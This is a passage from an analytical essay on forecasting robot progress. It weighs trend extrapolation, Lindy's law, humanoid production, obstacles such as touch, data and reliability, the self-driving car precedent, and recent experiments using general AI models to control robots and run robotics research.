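Anyone can therefore get almost any answer from Lindy's law by choosing a suitable date. This doesn't defeat the law, because the dates describe different trends. Since 1961, industrial robots have kept getting better and more numerous at some rate. Even that trend has been uneven, since Denain and Rivière describe a long plateau in the production of robotic arms before Chinese factories began to buy them in the 2010s. Output now doubles about every eight years, so although a forecaster can be fairly confident that this sort of progress will continue until 2035, it amounts to little more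 than one doubling.

The rapid progress that makes 2035 sound plausible is only about three years old. A forecaster who extrapolates the pace set by foundation models can't cite progress since 1961 as evidence that this pace will last, because the rate and the length of the record have to come from the same trend.

A different problem with the benchmark is that its record begins in July 2026, when measurement started, and the robots were presumably improving before then. If older evidence shows that they had been improving at a similar rate, the 83% is too high. If there is no such evidence, five months of scores are a very short record on which to base a nine-year forecast, and the forecaster has good reason to worry about the formula's result.

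Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, so these figures include the chance that the trend speeds up as well as that it slows down. METR's time horizons, for example, began to double faster than every seven months. If a quarter of all changes were accelerations, the 37% chance that the foundation-model trend ends within two years would mean about a 28% chance of a slowdown.

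The table also complicates Alexander's claim about the burden of proof. Under the rule, the progress of robot foundation models has a 63% chance of continuing for at least two more years, so a critic who says it will end sooner needs an argument. The chance that it will last until 2035 is only 27%, so a forecaster who predicts this needs one. The burden shifts from the critic to the forecaster when the forecast extends further into the future than the trend has already lasted. For a trend that began in mid-2023, this applies to forecasts beyond spring 2030.

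### How well extrapolation has worked

Lindy's law concerns when a trend will end. To test how far extrapolated forecasts usually miss, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the previous six years of data. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

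Their model is about as simple as a forecast can be:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest cost and added τ times the average of the most recent yearly changes. If m is the number of yearly changes used, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

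The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in estimating the average rate, which the forecast repeats every year. With five yearly changes, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 25.2 for one nine years ahead. The typical error on the logarithmic scale is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is about 4.6 times as large after nine years as after one.

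The real errors grew with the horizon roughly as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could account for this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They acknowledge that some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They found no significant tendency for progress to be slower than forecast up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, it was slightly slower, although they had much less data.

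This is the best evidence against the idea that any trend is likely to slow as soon as someone relies on it. It gives less reason to expect precise forecasts, particularly for anything that improves as fast as robots are supposed to, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Suppose that the cost of some robot task halves every year, that it behaves like the technologies in their sample, and that we have six years of data. The central forecast for nine years ahead is nine halvings. By their formulas, the typical error is about five halvings in either direction, so roughly two times in three the cost would be between a sixteenth and a sixteen-thousandth of today's. Forecasters should therefore report this range along with the central figure.

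Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Like fitted S-curves, a formula that combined the two laws matched past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it from the comparison.

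They also found that forecasts become less accurate further into the future: the square root of the logarithmic error rises by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom in 2030.

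*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that agreement between the two laws is not a reason to be more confident in a forecast, because when one law is too optimistic the other usually is as well, and by a similar amount. According to Nagy and colleagues, this happens because production tends to grow exponentially, which makes a fixed fall per year almost the same as a fixed fall per doubling of output.

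### Are these trends selected in hindsight?

People remember Moore's law because it lasted, and studying only the trends that lasted makes trends look more reliable than they are. Both studies have some of this bias. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using the full record, which forecasters at the time could not have seen. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excluded any technology abandoned after five years.

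The sample is also a strange one for judging robots, since none of the 53 technologies is a robot. By Farmer and Lafond's own classification, 39 of them belong to the chemical industry, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, the year before the oil crisis. Both studies also measure unit cost, which does not show whether a machine can do something it could not do before.

This objection weakens the evidence but doesn't invalidate it. Selection cannot easily explain why errors grew with the forecast horizon in such a regular way across so many products, and a forecaster who worries about it can widen the range or lower the expected rate. The objection is more damaging to Alexander's list, which includes only cases where people predicted a levelling-off too early. He leaves out the cases where they were right, which might now include solar power.

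The main difficulty for robot capability is that nobody can yet run the same test that Farmer and Lafond ran on thousands of forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to tell which forecasting methods are reliable. The same is true of forecasts of robot capability.

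### Extrapolating the production of robots

Cotra asked Lee whether to extend a yearly doubling in the output of robots with good enough bodies. The question is a useful test of how far a sceptic will follow a trend, because production is easier to count than capability. Cotra thinks she and Lee were arguing only because they disagreed about whether today's humanoids count, and so could not agree that a trend had begun. If the trend were clear, like those for solar panels and batteries, she would extrapolate it.

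Lee accepted this for output and cost because, once manufacturers have started to scale up, one can use Wright's law to calculate how much the cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. The evidence supports him. His doubts are about durability and the last 1% of a job. For most tasks, he expects companies to keep using a simpler machine for 90% of the work and paying a person to bring it the parts. The cost of humanoids could then fall as forecast without many companies wanting them.

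He said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. This appears to be happening already. Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. If that continued, manufacturers would build about 75 million in 2031.

They themselves call this projection speculative and say the current growth is probably anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. This demand could disappear long before it reached 75 million a year, and it is weak evidence of how many robots people would buy for their labour. Lee should probably not change his mind yet.

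The projection also depends on which robots we take the trend from. We could reasonably expect humanoids to follow the path of four-legged robots, which already have paying customers in inspection and security, or of more established machines. Starting from 16,000 humanoids in 2025, each trend gives a different date for an output of ten million a year:

| Trend applied to humanoids | Doubling time | Ten million a year in about |
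|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 2030 |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 2033 |
| Average of all robot types | 3 years | 2053 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 2101 |

The advice to extrapolate the trend is therefore incomplete, because someone has to choose which trend. That choice can move the date by seventy years, far more than the statistical error within any one trend. Some choices are better than others. The figure for arms is too pessimistic for a new product, because it comes from a mature market that already sells 570,000 a year. But the choice of row largely determines the forecast, so a forecaster who presents only the first row should defend choosing it.

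### Trends without causes

Many people object to extrapolation more generally. They say that a trend doesn't cause anything, so unless we know why a quantity has been growing, we have no reason to expect it to keep growing. For example, a driver who has covered 100 metres and is now ten metres from a wall should not expect to cover another 100.

Alexander could agree about the driver, because the wall is the kind of specific reason that overrides his default. The disagreement is about cases where nobody can identify such a reason. Farmer and Lafond's results are a fairly good answer for those cases. They used no information about why any particular cost had fallen, but their forecasts were still informative and they could say how large the errors would be. Knowing the causes also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. They mention that, for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of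 nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

But a trend lasts only as long as its causes do, whether or not the forecaster knows them. Moore's law and Wright's law fit past costs almost equally well, but if production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law and fall more slowly under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues had hardly any cases of falling production, so their data are little help in deciding which law is right. This matters for humanoids because their current buyers may not keep buying.

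Denain and Rivière show how to combine a trend with knowledge of its causes. They extended the trend in humanoid production and also estimated the supply of parts. A humanoid needs precision gears, called reducers, at each major joint, and the world currently makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If suppliers expand as planned, there will be enough for 1.5 to 3 million a year by 2030. The production trend gives about 16 million for that year, at least five times as many. They think suppliers could make enough for 5 to 15 million if demand surged hugely, so the supply of reducers doesn't rule out rapid growth. It is still a specific reason to expect fewer humanoids in 2030 than the trend implies, and we can track reducer production in the meantime.

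## The case that robots will improve more slowly than the trends suggest

The supply of reducers limits how many humanoids companies can build, but roboticists who expect slow progress mostly worry about what each robot will be able to do. They say robots lack a sense of touch, enough training data, reliability and durability, and that these problems will hold robots back whatever the trend has been so far. The critic in the opening dispute needs an argument from causes like this one.

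One difficulty with predicting a slowdown is that robots have always been clumsy and unreliable, so their past rate of progress already reflects these problems. An obstacle is a reason to expect a slowdown only if it will slow progress more in future than it has so far. Otherwise it shows only that robots have a long way to go, and a forecaster can allow for that by extending the same trend further.

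### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts but couldn't perceive things or move around as well as a one-year-old. He reasoned that animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and probably easier to copy. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg uses this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to explain why people expect too much of robots. Picking up a wine glass is easy for us, so we assume that a machine that wins at Go could do it too.

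People also misjudge how hard one robot skill is compared with another. In 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human ever has. The best robot a year earlier had needed more than 20 seconds. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI (2026) that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult, and that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Picking things up is hard partly because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot lifts them.

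But Moravec's paradox is a weak reason to expect progress in manipulation itself to slow down, because manipulation was just as hard in 2023, when the current burst of progress began. Abilities that evolved long ago also don't have to stay difficult for machines. Recognising objects by sight is ancient too, and computers learned to label photographs very well once they had enough examples.

### Touch

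Companies building humanoid robots hope to repeat what worked for speech, images and text, which was to collect a lot of data and train a neural network on it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, argues that all three successes relied on recording methods that people had already developed for other purposes. Telephone engineers, for example, knew which parts of a sound signal listeners need to understand speech, and writing had long since turned language into symbols that could be stored. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

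To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Yet when Brooks wrote this in September 2025, Tesla and Figure were planning to train their humanoids on videos of people at work, which don't record what those people feel.

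One argument that, unlike Moravec's paradox, implies a slowdown is that developers may have been working through the easier tasks first. Holson, who set the fifteen household challenges, points out that a robot can fold towels with hands that only open and close, little force at the wrist and a precision of one to three centimetres. It can also see whether it has a good grip. If developers have been choosing tasks like this, progress will slow when they run out and have to teach robots to find keys at the bottom of a bag.

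One of Brooks's readers pointed out that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a hospital requires. Another reader argued that someone who learned a task with touch and then lost that sense will struggle more than a machine that learned with other sensors from the start. This is a fair criticism of the match experiment, and the woman did eventually light the match. Brooks answered that he has nothing against other sensors and claims only that ordinary cameras won't be enough.

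With that concession, Brooks's argument applies only to a training method that companies can abandon. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has already built a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on them, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. If such devices became common, this cause of a slowdown would at least shrink. Brooks also has a stake in the dispute, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

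In December 2026 The Economist reported, in an article that the Hindustan Times republished, that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. But the article also quotes Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, who says that robot hands are still less sensitive. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Brooks's main point still holds, because a robot hand can apparently move as well as ours without feeling nearly as much.

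### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025) is more worried about the quantity of data. His figure of 100,000 years, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, is the time a person would need to read or view the text and images used to train a large AI model. As a rough check for text, someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would get through about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly what developers were using to train large language models.

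Training a robot requires video combined with the commands that moved the robot's motors. In August 2025, the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had spent just under a year collecting. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

This conclusion holds only if nobody ever collects data faster. Getting from one year of data to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if the amount doubles annually, and it has been growing faster than that. According to Sacra, the start-up Generalist trained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on more than half a million hours (about 57 years) of physical interaction. Part of this came from devices worn by people, so it isn't quite the data Goldberg had in mind, but if we count it, about 11 doublings remain. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording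 around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years, and manufacturers built more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025.

But hours of data are a poor measure of what a robot can learn. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of data from its working robots, but it all came from sorting parcels, which presumably does little to help a robot button a shirt. Companies already pay more for variety. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, sends cleaners covered in sensors into people's homes. The first three-hour visit is free, but later ones cost at least $10 an hour, because more recordings of the same home are worth less to the company.

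Goldberg rejects two shortcuts for now, online video and simulation. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can accurately recover the three-dimensional movements of fingers from flat images. Simulation works for flying, walking and backflips, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

It's also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg suspects that they need more, because physical tasks are more complex. The best evidence against this is Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026. The developers place a recording of a single demonstration, three to twelve seconds long, in the model's short-term memory, and the robot then attempts the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, and 83% of the time after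 ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence had needed about eight hours of data to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out, though that is probably harder than most of Generalist's tasks.

These results concern how much data a robot needs to learn one more task after very long general training, while Goldberg's gap concerns the general training. They still weaken his argument somewhat, because Generalist probably achieved them with a tiny fraction of 100,000 years of data. The company describes the tasks as simple and short, and says that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than trained ones. A robot that fails four times in ten is no use to most employers, but the results suggest that the need for data need not hold robots back for as long as Goldberg's figure implies.

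### Why the last few percent are hard

A job usually has many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. For a 50-step job, that chance is about 61% when each step is 99% reliable and about 95% when each is 99.9% reliable.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
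| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

S1, a model from the start-up Skild AI, learns tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one video. According to NVIDIA, it completed about 66% of individual steps in Skild's tests. At that rate, if it could not retry failed steps, it would complete ten in a row less than 2% of the time.

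The formula leaves out that robots can often retry a failed step. If a robot notices every failure and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, and it completes the 50-step job 99.5% of the time. But some failures, such as dropping an egg, can't be retried. If half of all failures are like that, the robot completes the job only 78% of the time.

Because errors compound, a small gain in reliability per step lets a robot complete much longer jobs, though sceptics often cite compounding as a reason to expect slow progress. When a robot's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the longest job it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. If engineers keep halving the failure rate at a steady pace, that length keeps doubling at the same pace.

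Progress would slow if failures became harder to remove as they became rarer, and they probably do, because engineers have fewer to study. A robot that fails 1% of the time gives them ten failures in every 1,000 attempts. At 0.01%, they need 100,000 attempts to see ten, and each may have a different cause. Some of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids, after being in use for a while, fell over when they crouched but worked fine once they stood up again. Engineers eventually discovered that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable, a fault that a laboratory demonstration would not have revealed.

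In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks bases a rule on this kind of experience. He has rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. In the laboratory, graduate students help the robot through its task, but a customer has nobody to do this. Brooks thinks a method needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. By that rule, the success rate on household tasks that robots first managed in 2025 would reach 99.9% in 2035 at the earliest, and 99.99% in 2045.

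Brooks bases the rule on nearly five decades in the field and offers no data for it. The rule also implies steady exponential progress rather than a slowdown, since a failure rate that falls tenfold every decade halves about every three years. Brooks and the optimists therefore disagree about how fast progress is, and he may be wrong to measure it in years. Engineers find rare failures by watching many attempts, so progress may depend more on the number of attempts. If the total number of attempts doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in 3.3 years, and another nine of reliability might take closer to three years than ten.

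### Bodies or brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding humanoids back. Cotra thinks their control software is a bigger problem than their bodies, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, particularly the hands, and he worries about energy use and the cost of repairs. The answer matters for forecasts because better AI could improve the software quickly, while motors, gears and cables may improve only as fast as mechanical engineering usually does.

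Teleoperation is a fairly good test of a robot's body, because a human does the thinking. In October 2024 Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, almost certainly under remote control. Their bodies were good enough for bartending, which supports Cotra. But in 2025 researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that makes a humanoid copy an operator's whole-body movements, and found that the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, so no improvement in software would have got the robot through a shift. Cotra seems to be right about short demonstrations, but Lee seems to be right about a day's work.

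The bodies are also improving, in some respects quickly. A year or two ago, Unitree's G1 humanoid could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. Operators now get five to fifteen minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest, so the share of time it can work has risen from roughly 10% to between 33% and 60%. Overheating is a serious defect, but the recent record gives no reason to expect slow progress in fixing it.

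The physical limit on robot prices has also turned out to be less strict than it sounded. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks argued that machines that lift real objects can't shrink the way computer chips did. He thought they might be four times as large as necessary, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by a factor of 3.6 between 2023 and 2025. Some of that drop may reflect sales of smaller models, but Brooks's reasoning leaves out savings from cheaper motors and mass production.

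Falls are harder to eliminate. Most humanoids have to balance actively, so they collapse if their motors stop. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape is eight times as heavy and, at the same speed, hits with eight times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a walking full-size humanoid. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures, and the company 1X makes its humanoid light and flexible to limit injuries. Robots on wheels avoid much of the problem but can't climb stairs.

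Robot parts wear out mostly through repeated movement. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent every two seconds would reach that number in about 15 months of continuous work. Human hands last for decades and heal when they are cut, and Lee thinks ordinary manufacturing may never reproduce this.

He also suggests redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs so that robots with bad hands can use them. That might make robots very useful, but it would not give them human physical performance, which includes working where people already work.

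### Self-driving cars

Sceptics point to self-driving cars as the closest precedent. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said that his eldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. A year later Ford promised to mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years, and private car ownership to decline as the DVD had by 2025.

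Ford and Zimmer were wrong. Urmson was closer, since Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about a year after his deadline. But teenagers could not ride alone until the summer of 2025, when Urmson's son was about 21. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo now offers accounts for teenagers in eight areas. Waymo's paid rides have also grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, and it operates in 15 markets.

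By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58, but this comparison excludes freeways. On 5 November three of the cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that such a car can identify everything on the road and still often fail to understand the context (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides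 on US freeways*, 2026).

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in 2026 that robot manipulation now feels the way self-driving cars did in 2015. If it developed at the same speed, robots would reach the stage Waymo was at in 2026 by about 2037. They would do some jobs better than people in a limited number of places, but would still sometimes fail in unusual situations.

The comparison with self-driving cars is inexact. A household robot can often fail without killing anyone, so companies could release it with lower reliability than a car. But driving is a single task in which the car should touch nothing but the road, while a general-purpose robot has to handle many kinds of objects. It isn't clear which difference matters more. We also can't infer how late such forecasts usually are from a single precedent that was chosen because its forecasts failed.

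More importantly, Urmson, Ford and Zimmer were announcing goals rather than extrapolating a measured trend, so their failures are weak evidence about whether extrapolation works. Lee's recollection that observers could not extrapolate Waymo's software from 99% to 99.99% is much better evidence against extrapolation, because those observers were trying to extend a trend in capability.

### Slow to improve or slow to spread

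Zimmer's forecast was about the share of rides, so it could have failed even if the cars had driven perfectly. Robots can spread slowly even while they improve quickly, although people often treat slow spread as evidence of slow improvement. Waymo still serves only 15 cities, but it has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which hurts the business but doesn't affect how well the cars drive.

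Factories have similar costs. *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* (Jacobs) reports an estimate by McKinsey's Ani Kelkar that the robot itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying it. Most of the rest pays for systems that protect people from the robot, so even a free robot would make deployment only about 20% cheaper. According to the research firm Counterpoint, more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research. That may be because robots can't do useful work yet or because they cost too much to install, and the shipment figures don't show which.

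Overheating motors and cars that misread construction zones are evidence against a forecast that robots will match human physical performance. Installation costs and empty taxis are not, because they concern how widely robots are used rather than what robots can do. Optimists, for their part, can't assume that a capable robot will be adopted quickly, since one that learns from a single demonstration may still take many years to reach most workplaces.

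Slow deployment can nevertheless slow improvements in capability, because robots in use supply training data. Goldberg proposes closing the data gap by using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell for narrow jobs, then training them on what they record at work, as Waymo and Ambi do. If few customers buy robots, developers will get less varied data and will take longer to discover rare failures. Companies can partly avoid this by paying for data directly. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai where people remotely operate robots in a mock convenience store, but the company thinks selling more robots is the better long-run solution.

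## The case that general AI models will make past robotics trends too slow

Since about 2023, developers have improved robots mostly by training specialised models on robot data. Some people think forecasts based on this record will underestimate future progress, because general AI models may take over robot control or speed up robotics research. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) makes this case. The Foundation for American Innovation published the essay, and ameliakmichael also published it on Substack.

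The past trend in robotics already includes both breakthroughs and obstacles, so an optimist who expects faster progress has to explain why the next breakthrough will add more than earlier ones did. The essay's answer is that the best general models have hardly contributed to robotics yet. Robot models typically contain a small, older language-and-vision model, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. These small models can already understand an instruction and find the cup on the table, so improvements in chatbots don't make robots better. Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. If general models could do a robot's work, robotics would benefit from the enormous investment in them, which its past trend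 doesn't reflect.

The essay describes two ways general models could make robotics progress faster than past trends suggest. They could control robots, either by themselves or by directing smaller models. They could also help researchers train better robot models, for instance by building more realistic simulations, extracting movements from existing video or inventing new training methods. Both routes might avoid the slow collection of robot data. The author admits that robots may need that data anyway, and that coding agents had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics when the essay appeared in August 2026.

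### General models as controllers

Experiments from that summer gave little reason to expect general models to take over robot control soon. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected language models to simulated robots and a real four-legged one. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, one command at a time, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. On balancing and other simple control problems, the models generally did better by writing a program to control the robot than by controlling it directly or training a controller through trial and error.

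The general models did far better on the kitchen tasks when they supervised a specialised robot model, but the specialised model did even better alone. The exception was three new tasks that the specialised model could never complete by itself, where the strongest general models helped. The general models were also too slow to control a legged robot, which needs about 83 commands a second. They produced one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated each command.

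*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on all 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra had no training for these tasks. It used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 published robot policies (systems that choose a robot's actions). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% with the same controls, so most of the improvement must have come from the model.

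Astra's lead was small and uneven. It picked the right object from a group 84% of the time and pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for any specialised policy on the block task. But on tasks that require precision, it succeeded only 4% of the time, while one specialised policy succeeded 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra, but not the other policies, written descriptions of the tasks. Astra held first place only briefly, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

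The results were much worse on real robot arms. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 trials they recorded, only one, a bowl-stacking task, fully succeeded. Because they never completed the official protocol, these trials give a poor estimate of Astra's success rate, but they are good evidence that it was not safe to let the model control a robot unsupervised.

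Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, got much better results from the same model, also on real arms. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups. The exception was folding both ends of a towel at once, which worked in three of five trials. They then built a faster version that carries out several movements before consulting the model again. The times and costs below are averages over successful trials:

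| Task | Original version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10, 37 minutes, $16.62 | 5 of 5, 8 minutes, $3.82 |
| Turning six dice to the same number | 10 of 10, 38 minutes, $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17 minutes, $7.52 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10, 11 minutes, $8.24 | 4 of 5, 4 minutes, $1.69 |
| Folding a towel one end at a time | 5 of 5, 51 minutes, $24.14 | Not tested |

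These samples are small. A robot with a true success rate of 60% would still succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time.

The two teams gave Astra very different tools and limits, which probably explains much of the contrast. Jia and colleagues let it write and revise its own programs, measure distances with a depth camera and take up to two hours. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it had ordinary colour images and at most 100 turns. Berman and colleagues had already found that giving Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the distance to any point in the image raised its success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

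Results also depend on whether the model can watch what happens. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on five tasks with real arms. Astra scored 41% when it had to write a complete program beforehand and 88% when it stayed in control and corrected its mistakes. This seems to contradict Berman and colleagues' finding that programs work better, but they tested older models, mostly on different problems. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way in *SEAR*, so the best method apparently depends on the model.

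Even the successful robots are slow. In one 49-minute assembly, Astra spent 68% of the time planning and reasoning and only 24% moving the robot. But sceptics can't count on them staying slow. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, better control software cut the median time Astra took to stand three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still far longer than a person would need. The average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13, with no change to the model.

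Such results led OpenAI to close its separate robotics team and move the researchers into its work on general models, as unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports. Early in the year, the researchers had expected to build on video models instead. The company was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is only weak evidence about the technology. In the same article, Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University says robots will still need small specialised models that run on board without a constant internet connection.

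General and specialised models may therefore be used together. In one set of 50 trials in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a specialised model supplied 86% of the movement steps, and Astra corrected or replaced the rest. *Next-Manip* (2026) uses a small classifier to choose whether the general or the specialised model controls the robot, so the general model doesn't have to run each time. If this arrangement becomes normal, fast and precise movement will still depend on specialised models, and their past trend will still be relevant to forecasts of it.

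### General models as researchers

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the second route. Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, is a co-author. With some human feedback, coding agents first built a system that returned the objects to their starting positions and checked whether each attempt had worked. The agents then ran the research themselves, reading papers, changing the training code, testing the result on real robots and studying the failures. They reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. On the pin task, they reached that rate faster than a leading method that relies on human help.

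The 99% success rate allows the robot eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of attempts would reach the same rate. The attempts weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its last failure, and recovering from failure is useful. Still, the result is further from factory reliability than it sounds. Two of the three agents also failed to push a T-shaped block into place on a real robot, although all three had solved the task in simulation.

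Wang and colleagues found that success in practice doesn't carry over well to new situations. In six cases, their agents practised a task on real arms until they succeeded ten times in a row. Only one of the six resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had set up, because the agents had rarely given themselves difficult starting positions. In simulation, Claude Opus 5's programs succeeded 88% of the time on tasks the model had practised and 33% on new ones.

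Agents can pass on what they learn as code. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol skills that Opus 5 had saved, its success rate on a difficult simulated benchmark rose from 47% to 61%. With skills it had saved itself, its success rate fell from 47% to 42%. A robotics company could copy a good collection of skills to every robot it owns.

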